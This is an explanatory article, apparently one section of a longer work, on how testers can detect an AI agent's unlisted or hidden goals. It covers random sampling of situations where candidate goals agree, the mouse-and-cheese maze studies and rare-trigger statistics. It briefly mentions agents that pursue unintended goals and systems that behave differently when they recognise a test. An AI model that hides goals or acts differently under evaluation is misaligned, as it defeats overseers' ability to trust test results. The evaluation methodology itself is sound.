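Dubova and colleagues also tested whether theory-driven choice would do better if scientists started with a good theory. In another 8,906 simulations, they first trained each scientist's theory on 10, 50 or 100 random observations, and the ranking of the strategies stayed the same. Groups whose members held more varied theories tended to have larger errors, although the researchers caution that their model leaves out features of earlier models in which such variety was useful.

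### Four psychology tasks with simpler theories

The disagreement strategy in these simulations searches only near observations that the scientists have already made, so it cannot search all possible experiments for the one on which the theories differ most. A tester with a list of mazes does not have this restriction. Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, ran a follow-up without it in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023).

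They replaced the artificial worlds with four established models of how people perform psychological tasks. The tasks were sorting objects into categories, choosing between lotteries, switching between two tasks, and the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink color of a word such as "green" or reads the word itself. Each model simulates a participant by giving the probability of a certain response under any permitted conditions. The theories are logistic regressions, simple statistical formulas for predicting probabilities.

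The study compared five strategies. "Model comparison" selects conditions purely by disagreement. It fits one regression in which the experimental factors can influence each other's effects and another in which they cannot, then picks the conditions where their predictions differ most. "Falsification" trains a small neural network to predict where the current theory's predictions will be most wrong and tests it there. "Least confident" picks the conditions where the theory's prediction of which response will occur is least certain. The other two are novelty and random choice.

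Each run started with ten evenly spaced conditions and went through 50 cycles of ten experiments. Musslick and colleagues repeated this 20 times for every pairing of task and strategy, for 400 runs in all. They scored each theory by its mean squared error over all permitted conditions. The table shows the estimated errors for three of the strategies.

| Task | Random | Model comparison | Falsification |
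|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.093 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.386 |
| Stroop | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Switching tasks | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Model comparison did worse than random choice on all four tasks. Its error was 39% higher for sorting objects and 37% higher for switching tasks, but only 4% higher for the Stroop task and 1% higher for the lotteries. On the switching task, the errors of model comparison and falsification grew from cycle to cycle, so the additional data made the theories worse. Novelty did about as well as random choice on all four tasks. So did the least confident strategy, except on the Stroop task, where it did worse.

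Falsification beat random choice on the lotteries, so a strategy guided by a theory can do better than chance selection. But the margin was small, and all the theories were poor on that task. The outcome is a probability between 0 and 1, so always predicting 50% would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, whereas every strategy ended above 0.38.

Musslick and colleagues attribute the losses to narrow sampling. Their maps of the chosen conditions support this, since model comparison and falsification sampled small parts of the space while random choice and novelty sampled more widely. They also cite a correlation of 0.51 between a theory's final error and the variance of the results it was fitted to. But a positive correlation means that runs with more varied results had larger errors, the opposite of what their explanation predicts. Differences between the tasks may account for the correlation,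 because the lotteries had both the largest errors and the most varied results.

Comparing strategies within each task is more useful, and the results are mixed. Model comparison collected much less varied results than random choice on every task and lost to it every time. The least-confident strategy collected even less varied results, yet it matched random choice on three of the four tasks. Falsification beat random choice on the lotteries, though its results there were also much less varied. Narrow sampling therefore risks producing a worse theory, but it doesn't always do so.

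### Missed clusters and missed classes

Dasgupta's simple learner never requested a label from one of the four groups of points. Active learning researchers call this the *missed cluster effect*. When a learner overlooks an entire category it should recognize, they call it the *missed class effect*. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) measured the missed class effect on a task in which a program finds certain kinds of names in a text.

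Their learner, like Dasgupta's, requested labels where its current answer was least certain, not where several candidates disagreed. If the first few examples include none from a category, such a learner can be confident but wrong about that category and so request no labels from it.

To create a severe case, Tomanek and colleagues combined news articles with biomedical texts. The learner had to find mentions of cancers, which occurred in 5,667 of the 13,804 sentences, and mentions of people, which occurred in 974. No sentence contained both. In a run whose starting examples contained neither, the learner requested labels for one word or punctuation mark at a time and ignored mentions of people for over 4,000 of them. When it requested labels for whole sentences, it ignored mentions of people for almost 30,000 words and punctuation marks, or about 1,200 sentences of average length. A random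 selection of 1,200 sentences would have included about 85 that mentioned people.

Anyone who had stopped the learner before that point would have seen a reasonably good score on cancers and no sign that it could not recognize people at all. It recovered by accident, when it occasionally mistook a mention of a person for a doubtful mention of a cancer and requested a label. The label made it less confident about similar words, so it requested labels for more of them and improved quickly.

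When the learner requested whole sentences, it learned about people faster with random selection than with active learning from most starting sets. When it requested single words, random selection did worse than active learning from every starting set, because fewer than 1% of the words referred to people, so random draws rarely included one.

The missed class effect was also weaker on ordinary collections of text. In one set of biomedical articles, 26% of the sentences that mentioned the common category also mentioned the rare one. A learner that requested whole sentences about the common category therefore came across the rare one too, and the effect hardly hurt it. The tester would have benefited in the same way if some of the 400 mazes where the candidates differ had contained doors.

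Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, compared active learning with random choice in more typical conditions. They tested every combination of four active learning methods, five datasets, seven kinds of text classifier and two batch sizes, three times each. Active learning scored below random choice in 51.82% of the comparisons, and 0.74% lower on average. The exception was when the classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Active learning then scored below random choice in only 7.71% of comparisons, and about 1% higher on average. Ghose and Nguyen did not test large language models.

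One of the four methods picks the texts that look most different from those already labeled. It had the worst record, losing to random choice in 70% of its comparisons. This result and the losses of Dubova's novelty seekers suggest that a tester should not choose situations just because they are the strangest.

### Studies in which disagreement wins

Choosing tests by disagreement can also beat choosing them at random by a wide margin when nobody has written down the correct theory in advance. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) used a simulated agent's choices to try to work out how it learns from rewards, a problem close to inferring a goal. Each experiment was a schedule that fixed which of the agent's actions would earn a reward at each step.

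Their program starts with the results of two random experiments. It trains many small neural networks to imitate the agent, with a penalty on complexity that keeps them simple enough to interpret. It selects several that predict well, searches for the schedule on which their predictions differ most, and runs the agent on it. Then it trains new networks from scratch on all the data and repeats the process. For two kinds of agent, the program needed a fifth to a tenth as many experiments as random choice to reach the same quality. It was better at predicting the agent's behavior in new experiments and at recovering the structure of its learning rule.

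In this program, a theory that is missing from the candidates in one cycle can be added in the next, and the networks are flexible enough to represent the true learning rule. Éltető and colleagues accept that random experiments can do better than disagreement-driven ones when the available models are too restricted. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) likewise found that such a mismatch between the models and the truth predicts biased results from adaptive experiments, and that the bias is milder when more observation noise is built into the models.

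Training new candidate networks would not necessarily solve the problem with the doors, because the data collected so far would contain no doors. The new networks might disagree about how the agent responds to a door, but a penalty on complexity encourages all of them to ignore a feature that has never mattered in the data.

In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared methods of choosing experiments on 400 simulated physical systems. Each method started with a set of theories that could all lack the same mechanism, such as an outside force or an effect that levels off. With up to 32 experiments, a method that chose them by disagreement recovered the exact mechanism in 57.75% of the systems, compared with 47% for a method that spread its experiments evenly over the possibilities. The main comparison did not include a method that chose experiments at random.

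In this study, choosing experiments by disagreement worked better than spreading them evenly. This is probably because exact recovery requires both noticing a discrepancy and working out which new mechanism explains it. Once several explanations are available, experiments on which they disagree are the efficient way to choose among them. The best method in the study recovered 89.5%. It proposed each new mechanism together with an experiment to test whether that mechanism was needed, and it kept a fixed amount of exploration to cover the whole range of permitted experiments.

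### Objections to the simulations

Jessica Hullman, who works on data visualization, discussed the preprint by Dubova and colleagues in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She finds it plausible that experimenters who follow their theories study too narrow a range of conditions, but she doubts that anyone can choose experiments without a theory. To draw at random from a set of possible experiments, a scientist must first decide what belongs in the set, and that decision reflects a view about what matters.

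A commenter on the post made the same point, that the simulated world has a fixed list of properties, whereas real scientists often don't know which properties are relevant and discover new ones as they go. Dubova replied that scientists planning a particular experiment usually choose from a limited set of options, and that she knew of no practical way to simulate learning about an unlimited world.

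This objection is less serious for a tester who has a fixed collection of 1,000 mazes and can draw from it by number, but it still applies when deciding which mazes to build. If the designers didn't think to include doors, no method of drawing from the collection will reveal the agent's interest in them.

The same commenter argued that the simulated strategies are weak versions of the real ones. A scientist who wants to refute a theory asks which result would contradict its central claim and may test an extreme case right away. The simulated falsification strategy samples only near an observation that the theory already explains badly. Dubova suspected that her version was, if anything, more favorable to falsification, because a graded error is usually more informative than a pass or fail. The objection also applies to the disagreement strategy, but the study by Musslick and colleagues partly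 answers it there, because their model comparison strategy could pick any permitted condition and still lost on all four tasks.

The scoring probably also favors random choice. Both studies measure a theory's error over the whole space of possibilities, which rewards sampling all of it. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that a community of specialists, each with a good theory of one region, would score badly under their rules even if it served science well. They also leave out the time and effort experiments take, although a theory may point to experiments that are quicker or easier to run. Musslick and colleagues note that they tried only four simulated participants and one kind of theory. Dubova has said it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

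There are still reasons to take the results seriously. Dubova reports that she and her coauthors had expected falsification and experiments that settle disagreements to do better, and that they ran many more simulations to find out what had gone wrong. Another commenter described a similar pattern in real research. Economists once disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, a standard concept in game theory, predicts how people play. Supporters tended to choose games in which it predicted well, and skeptics chose games in which it failed. According to the commenter, this led to the idea of testing the theory on randomly selected games.

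Hullman suggests a compromise: define the larger set of cases first, then sample from it. She takes an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Researchers who study overconfidence may ask whether Rome or New York is further south, which people tend to get wrong because Rome is warmer but further north. A fairer study would draw its questions from all possible pairs of large cities. This still relies on someone's idea of which cases count, but other people can inspect and criticize that idea.

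### From accurate theories to unlisted goals

A theory can be accurate on average and still miss a goal that isn't among the candidates. "Reach the top-right corner" fails only in the 30 mazes with doors, so it would score well in a study like Dubova's or Musslick's. So even though random choice succeeded in those studies, that isn't evidence that a few random tests would reveal rare behavior that none of the candidates predicts.

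The poor results with a 10% random share do not apply directly here either. Dubova's scientists retrained their theories on all their observations together, including the random ones, so a surprising observation shifted the theory only a little. A tester can keep the random runs separate and compare each one with what the candidates predict. A single run to a door might then be enough to prompt a closer look. The share of random tests needed could be smaller or larger than 10%, depending on how rare the deviation is.

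The gap between how well a theory fits the experimenter's own data and how well it fits the world is more relevant to testers. This gap can arise whenever a selection rule keeps the tests within a narrow range and the experimenter judges the theory by those same tests. Testers who want to report how well their leading candidate predicts the agent should therefore test it on situations they chose without looking at the candidates' predictions.

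Ma and colleagues came closest to measuring detection itself. In 200 additional systems, their method could not propose the true mechanism, so the correct conclusion was that none of the available theories was right. Their method reached that conclusion in 88% of the systems and wrongly accepted a theory in 5.5%. A version that used the same statistical test but chose its experiments separately from its proposed mechanisms reached it in 70%. The method that spread its experiments evenly reached it in only 42%, so it left most of the missing mechanisms undetected.

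## Finding where the candidates agree, with a maze-solving agent as the example

Testers have to find the agreement region before they can run an agent in it. They can find it without running the agent, because the region depends only on what the candidate goals predict. They list what can vary between situations, work out what each candidate predicts, and mark where the predictions coincide. They then record the shared prediction and estimate how much of the agent's real use falls in the region.

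### Mapping the situations

In a simple setting, testers can list every situation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then tested them in mazes with two objects. Four colors and six shapes gave 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair, not just on pairs that seemed likely to be informative.

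Most settings have far too many situations for this, so testers list features instead. A maze's features might be its size, the layout of its walls, the position of the cheese and anything else it contains. The list should include features that no candidate mentions. In the invented example with 1,000 mazes, a tester who had listed doors would notice that doors occur only where the candidates agree, which is reason enough to run the agent in a maze with a door.

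The testers then turn each candidate into a prediction. Langosco and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first treats the goal as a reward function *R* and assumes the agent follows a course of action *τ* with a probability proportional to exp(*R*(*τ*)), so courses with higher reward are more likely but not certain. Suppose a run can end only at the cheese or in the corner, and the goal gives a reward of 3 for the cheese and 0 for the corner. The predicted chance of ending at the cheese is e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. If the reward for the cheese were 1, the chance would be about 73%, so the testers have to decide both what the goal is and how strongly the agent pursues it.

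The second way is to train new agents on the candidate goal and watch what they do. Testers can't practically compute the exact probability of every course of action with this method, but they can estimate how often the agents end up in the corner.

Once they have the predictions, the testers mark the situations where all the candidates agree. They should also mark those where the candidates almost agree. If one candidate predicts the corner 95% of the time and another 94%, the situation counts as a disagreement, but if the two candidates are equally likely beforehand, a test there has an expected information gain of only about 0.0003 bits. Testers who choose tests by information gain will probably stop before they reach it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar allowance when they classify training levels, counting a level as distinguishing only if some policy that is best for the wrong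 goal falls short on the right goal by more than a chosen amount *C*. If *C* is above zero, some levels may be neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing.

For each situation in the agreement region, the testers write down the shared prediction before running the agent. A useful prediction gives a frequency for every possible outcome, such as "ends in the corner in 95% of runs and somewhere else in 5%". Without this written prediction, a tester who sees the agent end outside the corner has nothing to compare the result with and can easily explain it away.

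To estimate how much real use falls in the region, the testers randomly sample situations from records of that use, or from their best guess about it, and look up each one on the map. The result may differ a lot from the share in the test collection. For example, the candidates agree in 60% of the invented mazes, but they might agree in 90% of the mazes in real use if users nearly always put the cheese in the corner.

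### Candidates too vague to map

A candidate goal is too vague if two people who both understand it could predict different behavior in the same situation. For example, "Go to the top right" could mean going to the top-right square of the maze, going anywhere near that square, or moving up and right whenever possible.

When a candidate goal is vague, testers can wrongly conclude that it agrees with another because it permits the same behavior without predicting it. Suppose the cheese is a few squares from the top-right corner, and the candidates are "reach the cheese" and "go to the top-right area". An agent that cared only about the area could stop anywhere in it and would reach the cheese only by chance, so the two goals predict different behavior in this maze. A tester might still mark them as agreeing, because an agent that reaches the cheese has also gone to the top-right area. The tester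 would then have wrongly classed a useful test as uninformative.

A candidate such as "sometimes the cheese, sometimes the corner" causes the same trouble, because it fits any run that ends in either place. It becomes usable once someone adds a rule for which mazes lead to which outcome. Other candidates are precise in most situations but make no prediction in some. For example, "reach the cheese" predicts nothing about a maze without cheese. Testers should label such situations separately and not count them as agreement.

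Testers can find vague candidates by having two people independently predict the behavior each candidate implies in the same sample of situations. If their predictions for a candidate differ, the testers can split that candidate into several precise versions and map each one separately.

### The mouse-and-cheese network

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The first network trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with it somewhere in the top-right 2-by-2 block, and so on up to a 15-by-15 block. They then tested the networks with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Networks trained with larger blocks found the cheese more often, but the mouse was still somewhat drawn to the corner unless the block was quite large.

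Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with the 5-by-5 block. When the cheese was outside that block, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. The obvious candidate goals were therefore "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right square".

It is easy to map where these two goals agree because the mouse always starts at the bottom left and the mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. If the cheese lies on the path to the top-right square, both goals predict that the mouse will reach the cheese, which ends the run. Otherwise, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right square separate at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. The table shows where the goals agree and which mazes the researchers kept for their analysis.

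| Position of the cheese | "Reach the cheese" predicts | "Reach the top-right square" predicts | Do the goals agree? | Kept for the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the path to the top-right square | the cheese | the cheese, which is on the way | yes | no |
| Off that path, inside the 5-by-5 block | the cheese | the top-right square | no | no |
| Off that path, outside the block | the cheese | the top-right square | no | yes |

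The team's detailed prediction questions about the mouse's behavior left out the same mazes, those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the 5-by-5 block. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), who supervised the project, explains that team members wrote down their predictions individually to guard against hindsight and "to notice where we really were surprised". He published the questions so that readers could make predictions too.

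For the analysis, Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the mouse once in each. They then discarded the same two kinds of maze, which left 5,239. This made sense because they wanted to find out how the mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner when it cannot have both. But it removed 48% of the mazes, including all those where the two goals agree.

In the remaining mazes, they used a logistic regression on three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the straight line and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The regression was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese. In an earlier online account, the team had reported 83.3% against a baseline of 69.1%, using four distances. They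 later dropped the fourth because its effect was in an unexpected direction and looked like a statistical artifact.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze influences which one it follows. Their regression makes the vague candidate "sometimes the cheese, sometimes the corner" specific enough to give a prediction for each maze, although the predictions are wrong in more than one maze in six.

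Langosco and colleagues had used a similar filter in another experiment. They trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of runs, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

### What is known about the omitted mazes

When the cheese is on the path to the corner, both goals predict that the mouse reaches the cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in all 10,000 mazes before discarding any, so they could have checked this prediction with almost no extra work. They only needed to count how often the mouse failed to reach the cheese when it was on the path, but they do not report this number.

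Some of the omitted mazes are probably safe to ignore. The mouse reliably reached the cheese in training, where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block. The team later drew heat maps of how often the mouse found the cheese in 10,000 random mazes, and it always succeeded when the cheese was in the block. But all 10,000 mazes had a decision square, so they include none where the two goals agree.

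Neither the training nor the heat maps cover the remaining mazes, where the cheese is outside the block but on the path to the corner. The mouse may well behave there as both goals predict, since it only has to follow a path that both favor.

### Runs that ended in neither place

In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one that the team often used as an example, it settled on the right-hand side, far below the 5-by-5 block. In their first account, the researchers admitted that they had dismissed such cases as "exceptions" because they expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. They called this a mistake and concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than those two.

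Their main statistic could not have revealed the problem, because the regression predicted only whether the mouse reached the cheese. A run that ended in the corner and a run that ended at neither the corner nor the cheese both counted as "no". If every run that missed the cheese had stopped short of the corner, the accuracy would still have been 82.4%. Mini and colleagues mention the stray runs in a footnote but don't say how common they were.

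Brown and Young avoided this by recording, for each pair of objects, how often the agent reached the first, how often it reached the second, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They also scored their model of the agents on how well it predicted all three outcomes, so a model that ignored the third would have scored worse when that outcome was common.

The stray run in the team's example happened in a maze with a decision square, where the two candidates predicted different behavior. A tester looking for disagreement could have chosen that maze, so the run is not evidence that the agent would behave unexpectedly in the omitted mazes. The team saw the run but treated it as an exception. Testers who examine mazes where the candidates agree could make the same mistake even more easily, because a run that contradicts every candidate's prediction is easier to dismiss as a fluke.

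### Turning a surprise into a new candidate

A single odd run may be noise, so the first step is to run the agent again in the same situation. The number of repeats needed depends on how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes. With the mouse, the researchers could instead read off the probability of each move at every square and draw the results as arrows on the maze. Turner prefers these maps to individual runs, which he says add a lot of noise.

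If the behavior persists, the testers need to find out whether the agent was trying to do what a candidate predicts and failing. An agent that stops halfway to the corner may want to be there, or it may be stuck. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell the difference. They compare how probable a run is under two mixtures. One consists of policies that pursue no particular goal, and the other of agents that pursue various reward functions:

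*p*agt(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*),

where the sum runs over reward functions *R* and *η*(*R*) is the weight each one has before the run. If runs are more probable on average under the mixture of goal-directed agents, the agent is probably pursuing something. For this purpose the sum has to include many more goals than the testers' own candidates. If it included only "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", a mouse that competently pursued some third goal would look incompetent.

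Turner's experiments provide more direct evidence about why the mouse stopped short. He edited a maze so that its top-right open square was higher up, and measured how this changed the activity halfway through the network. He calls this difference the "top-right vector". When he added it to the network's activity in the maze where the mouse had stopped short, the mouse went to the top-right corner. It did the same in two other mazes. This makes it unlikely that the mouse had been unable to find its way, although a network with altered activity is not quite the same system. Testers who cannot alter a network could move the cheese to the corner of the same maze and see whether the mouse gets there.

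Once the testers have ruled out noise and incapacity, they can look for a goal that would explain the behavior. Turner got the idea for his vector from an observation by Peli Grietzer, another member of the team. The network's input is a picture of fixed size, with extra wall around the smaller mazes. A 3-by-3 maze, for example, has 11 squares of wall on each side. Grietzer noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when the maze's top-right open square was closer to the top-right corner of the picture.

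This observation leaves out where the mouse goes when the attraction is weak, so it is not yet a candidate goal. A precise version might be "go to the top-right square if it is within five squares of the picture's corner, and otherwise go as far right as possible". The five-square limit is invented, and a tester would have to check the whole rule in new mazes, because it will fit the mazes it was based on.

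The new candidate also changes which mazes the candidates agree on. In a small maze where the cheese lies on the path to the top-right square, the two original goals both predict that the mouse reaches the cheese. The new candidate predicts that the mouse turns off that path to the right, so it misses the cheese if the cheese is beyond the turning. Mazes like this were in the agreement region, and Mini and colleagues left them out. The new candidate puts them in the disagreement region, so testers who choose mazes by disagreement now have a reason to run them.

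## Testing a random sample of the agreement region

Once testers have mapped the agreement region, they can run the agent in situations drawn from it at random. They don't need to guess what the unlisted goal might be, only to draw enough situations that the agent is likely to depart from the shared prediction in at least one of them.

### How many random tests find a deviation

Suppose that the agent deviates in a share *e* of the situations in the region. One random test misses all of these situations with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent tests miss them with probability

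(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

In the invented example, 30 of the 600 mazes where the candidates agree have doors, so *e* is 5%. After 59 random tests in those mazes, the chance of having missed every door is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the testers have about a 95% chance of testing at least one maze with a door. If they draw from all 1,000 mazes, *e* falls to 3% and they need 99 tests for the same chance. Testers who choose mazes by information gain never test one with a door.

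About 40 of the 99 draws from the whole collection land in mazes where the candidates disagree. These extra draws are useful because an unlisted goal could show up there too, and testers who stopped after three runs in those mazes have barely checked for one.

The formula assumes that testers can draw the same maze twice. If they never repeat a maze, they need 56 draws instead of 59. The reduction is larger when a deviation is rare and the collection is small. If only one of the 600 mazes had a door, testers would need 1,796 draws with repeats allowed to have a 95% chance of finding it, but only 570 without repeats.

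### Telling a deviation from an ordinary mistake

The agent also strays from its goal in 5% of its runs. In 59 tests, about three runs would end away from the corner even if no maze had a door. With the doors, the testers should expect between five and six such runs, about half of them ordinary mistakes and half runs to a door. Counting these runs does not reliably show whether the agent has a hidden goal, because an agent without one would still produce six or more in about 7% of such samples.

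Running each surprising maze three more times works better. An ordinary mistake recurs all three times with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. An agent that pursues doors goes to the door all three times with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. The reruns add about nine tests if there are no doors and about 17 if there are.

Testers can also accept a surprise as real if it happens again in at least two of the three reruns. The table compares the two rules. The last column exceeds 59 because the agent sometimes fails to go to the door, either on the first run or on the reruns.

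| Rule | An ordinary mistake passes | A run to a door passes | First runs needed for a 95% chance of a confirmed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reruns out of three | 0.0125% | 86% | 73 |
| At least two out of three | 0.7% | 99% | 63 |

With about three ordinary mistakes per sample, the looser rule raises a false alarm in about 2% of samples. That rate is reasonable if a false alarm only means the testers have to do a few more runs.

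Both rules assume that the agent's mistakes are independent from one run to the next. If the agent always does the same thing in the same maze, reruns provide no new information, and the testers have to change a small detail of the maze instead.

The rules also assume that a real deviation appears nearly every time, which may not be true. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports experiments in which language models received the same prompts 100 times each under fixed settings. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few runs and settled at a higher value only after many more. An agent that went to the door in 30% of its runs would meet the three-out-of-three rule only 2.7% of the time, even though it would be straying six times as often as usual. Testers who suspect an intermittent deviation should run the maze more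 times and compare how often the agent goes to the door with the expected 5%.

Testers should spend the first round on different mazes instead of repeating runs in the same ones. If the agent goes to doors 30% of the time in 5% of mazes, and never in the rest, 60 runs in 60 random mazes have a 60% chance of including a run to a door. If the testers run 20 random mazes three times each, the chance falls to 49%.

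### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the testers run *n* random tests and confirm no deviation. They can turn the formula around and ask how large *e* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a clean result. They set (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = −2.996. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After *n* clean tests, the true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that *n* is above 30. The limit is about 5% after 59 clean tests and 1% after 300. The true share may well be zero. The 95% means that the method sets the limit too low in at most 5% of samples.

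The limit has to allow for deviations that the rerun rule fails to confirm. Under the three-out-of-three rule, a test in a maze with a door confirms a deviation only 81% of the time, so 59 clean tests put the limit at 6.2% instead of 5.1%.

The limit applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. If they drew evenly from the 600 mazes, the limit is on the share of mazes in the collection, which may differ from the share of real use. Suppose users choose each maze with a door ten times as often as each maze without one. Doors would then appear in 34% of users' runs in this region, although only 5% of its mazes have them. Testers can avoid this gap by sampling from records of real use.

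The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the testers draw 12 maze layouts and make five versions of each by changing the colors. If doors are part of the layout, the 60 runs give only 12 independent chances to find a door, and the limit is 22% instead of 5%. The limit is also unreliable if the system recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, because its behavior in the sample then doesn't represent its behavior in use.

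Finally, testers need to fix the rule for what counts as a deviation before they see the results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends partly on the scoring rule, since a judge who flags borderline cases will count more harms. Each limit holds only for the rule used to calculate it. Testers who see a run stop one square short of the corner and then decide that this is close enough have changed the rule to suit the result.

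The same applies to the number of tests. Testers who restart the count after each surprise will eventually get 59 clean runs in a row, whatever the true share of surprises. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit on the probability that the next test shows a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often testers look at the results and whenever they decide to stop. It suits testers who already know about the doors and want to know what else they may have missed.

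The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that this probability is below some value *u*. Each test multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + *λ*(*u* − *x*),

where *x* is 1 if the test shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true probability is *u* or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so a large gain is evidence that it is lower. With *u* = 5% and *λ* = 1, the gambler's wealth grows by 5% with each clean test. It reaches 20 times the starting amount, which corresponds to 95% confidence, after 62 tests. The full method needs more tests than this because it averages over many bet sizes and starting times. The starting times matter because each newly found failure lowers the probability that remains.

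### Rare triggers

The number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of situations with a deviation.

| Share of situations with a deviation | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

If users run an agent a million times a day, they will come across a one-in-a-million trigger about once a day. Testers who run 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

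Kaur describes the same difficulty in terms of evidence. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, testers should look for procedures that are much more likely to bring out the harm in an unsafe model than in a safe one, rather than use larger benchmarks.

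Even very large samples leave some doubt. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some combinations of language model and question template produced no failures within the testing budget, but the upper limit on their failure rate was still 5.3 in a million. When failures occurred, they clustered at a few values of certain parameters and were spread fairly evenly across the values of others, such as the names and places in the question. A value that triggers failures in this way is rare in a random sample but easy to reproduce once someone knows it.

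In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small samples. For each query, they estimated the probability *p* that a model's answer would show a specified behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores to predict the highest score in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

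This works when the probability rises gradually from ordinary queries to dangerous ones. It would not reveal the doors, because the agent strays 5% of the time in every maze without a door, whether or not other mazes have doors. A sample without doors therefore contains no trend to extrapolate.

### Why a fixed list offers less protection

If an agent's goal makes it deviate from the shared prediction in 5% of the mazes, testers who draw 59 mazes at random have a 95% chance of including at least one where it deviates, whichever mazes those are. A fixed list of 59 varied mazes, used for every agent, lacks this advantage. For any such list, some possible goal matches the shared prediction in all 59 mazes and deviates in others, so testers who use the list will miss that goal every time.

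This protection comes from drawing the mazes at random. Testers can reuse a random list for an agent whose training had nothing to do with it. The list stops working once developers train agents on those mazes or choose among agents by their results on them, so testers should draw a new list for each new version of the agent.

The statistician Douglas Wiens has studied a related problem in regression, where an experimenter fits a simple formula, such as a straight line, that is only approximately right. In the *minimax* approach, the experimenter assumes that the truth departs from the formula in some unknown way, within a limit on the total size of the departure, and chooses test points that minimize the worst possible error. Wiens (2023), in *Jittering and Clustering*, recalls a 1992 proof that when test points can lie anywhere in a continuous range, every fixed finite list has an infinite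 worst-case error. The departure could be enormous at exactly the listed points and absent everywhere else, which would ruin the fitted line while adding nothing to the total.

The maze testers face the reverse problem, since the agent behaves as predicted at the tested points and differently elsewhere. In both cases the chosen points don't represent the rest, and choosing them at random helps. Wiens simulated 1,000 experiments that each drew ten points at random from short intervals covering half of the range, and their average error was close to the theoretical best. Wiens also calculated that the error falls as the intervals widen towards the whole range. As with the mazes, the guarantee holds only on average over the draws, and any particular set of points again has an unlimited worst-case error.

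Testers should also run the sampled mazes in random order. *A Note on Minimax Robustness of Designs Against Correlated or Heteroscedastic Responses* (2023) cites a result that random selection or random ordering can keep a design optimal for large samples even when the errors in successive tests are related.

### How many tests to reserve

Marple, Gorsich and colleagues tested both the disagreement region and the agreement region when they mapped how fast a military vehicle can cross different kinds of ground (*An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps*, 2020). Each test was a physics simulation that could take more than a week on a 20-core computer. A committee of 20 neural networks predicted the vehicle's speed class. The researchers ran most simulations under conditions where no more than half of the committee agreed on a class, but they reserved one-eighth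 of each batch of 32 or 64 for conditions where more than half agreed.

In trials on a known test map, this reserve slowed learning only slightly, and the program quickly and consistently found all five speed classes. With the same one-eighth reserve, the program later passed 95% accuracy on a three-variable problem after 148 simulations, compared with 404 for random choice. These results show that a program can keep a reserve and still learn quickly, but they don't show that one-eighth is the right size for finding an unlisted goal. Marple and colleagues chose the fraction using a single map whose answers they already had. They also placed the reserved points as far as possible from earlier ones instead of drawing them at random.

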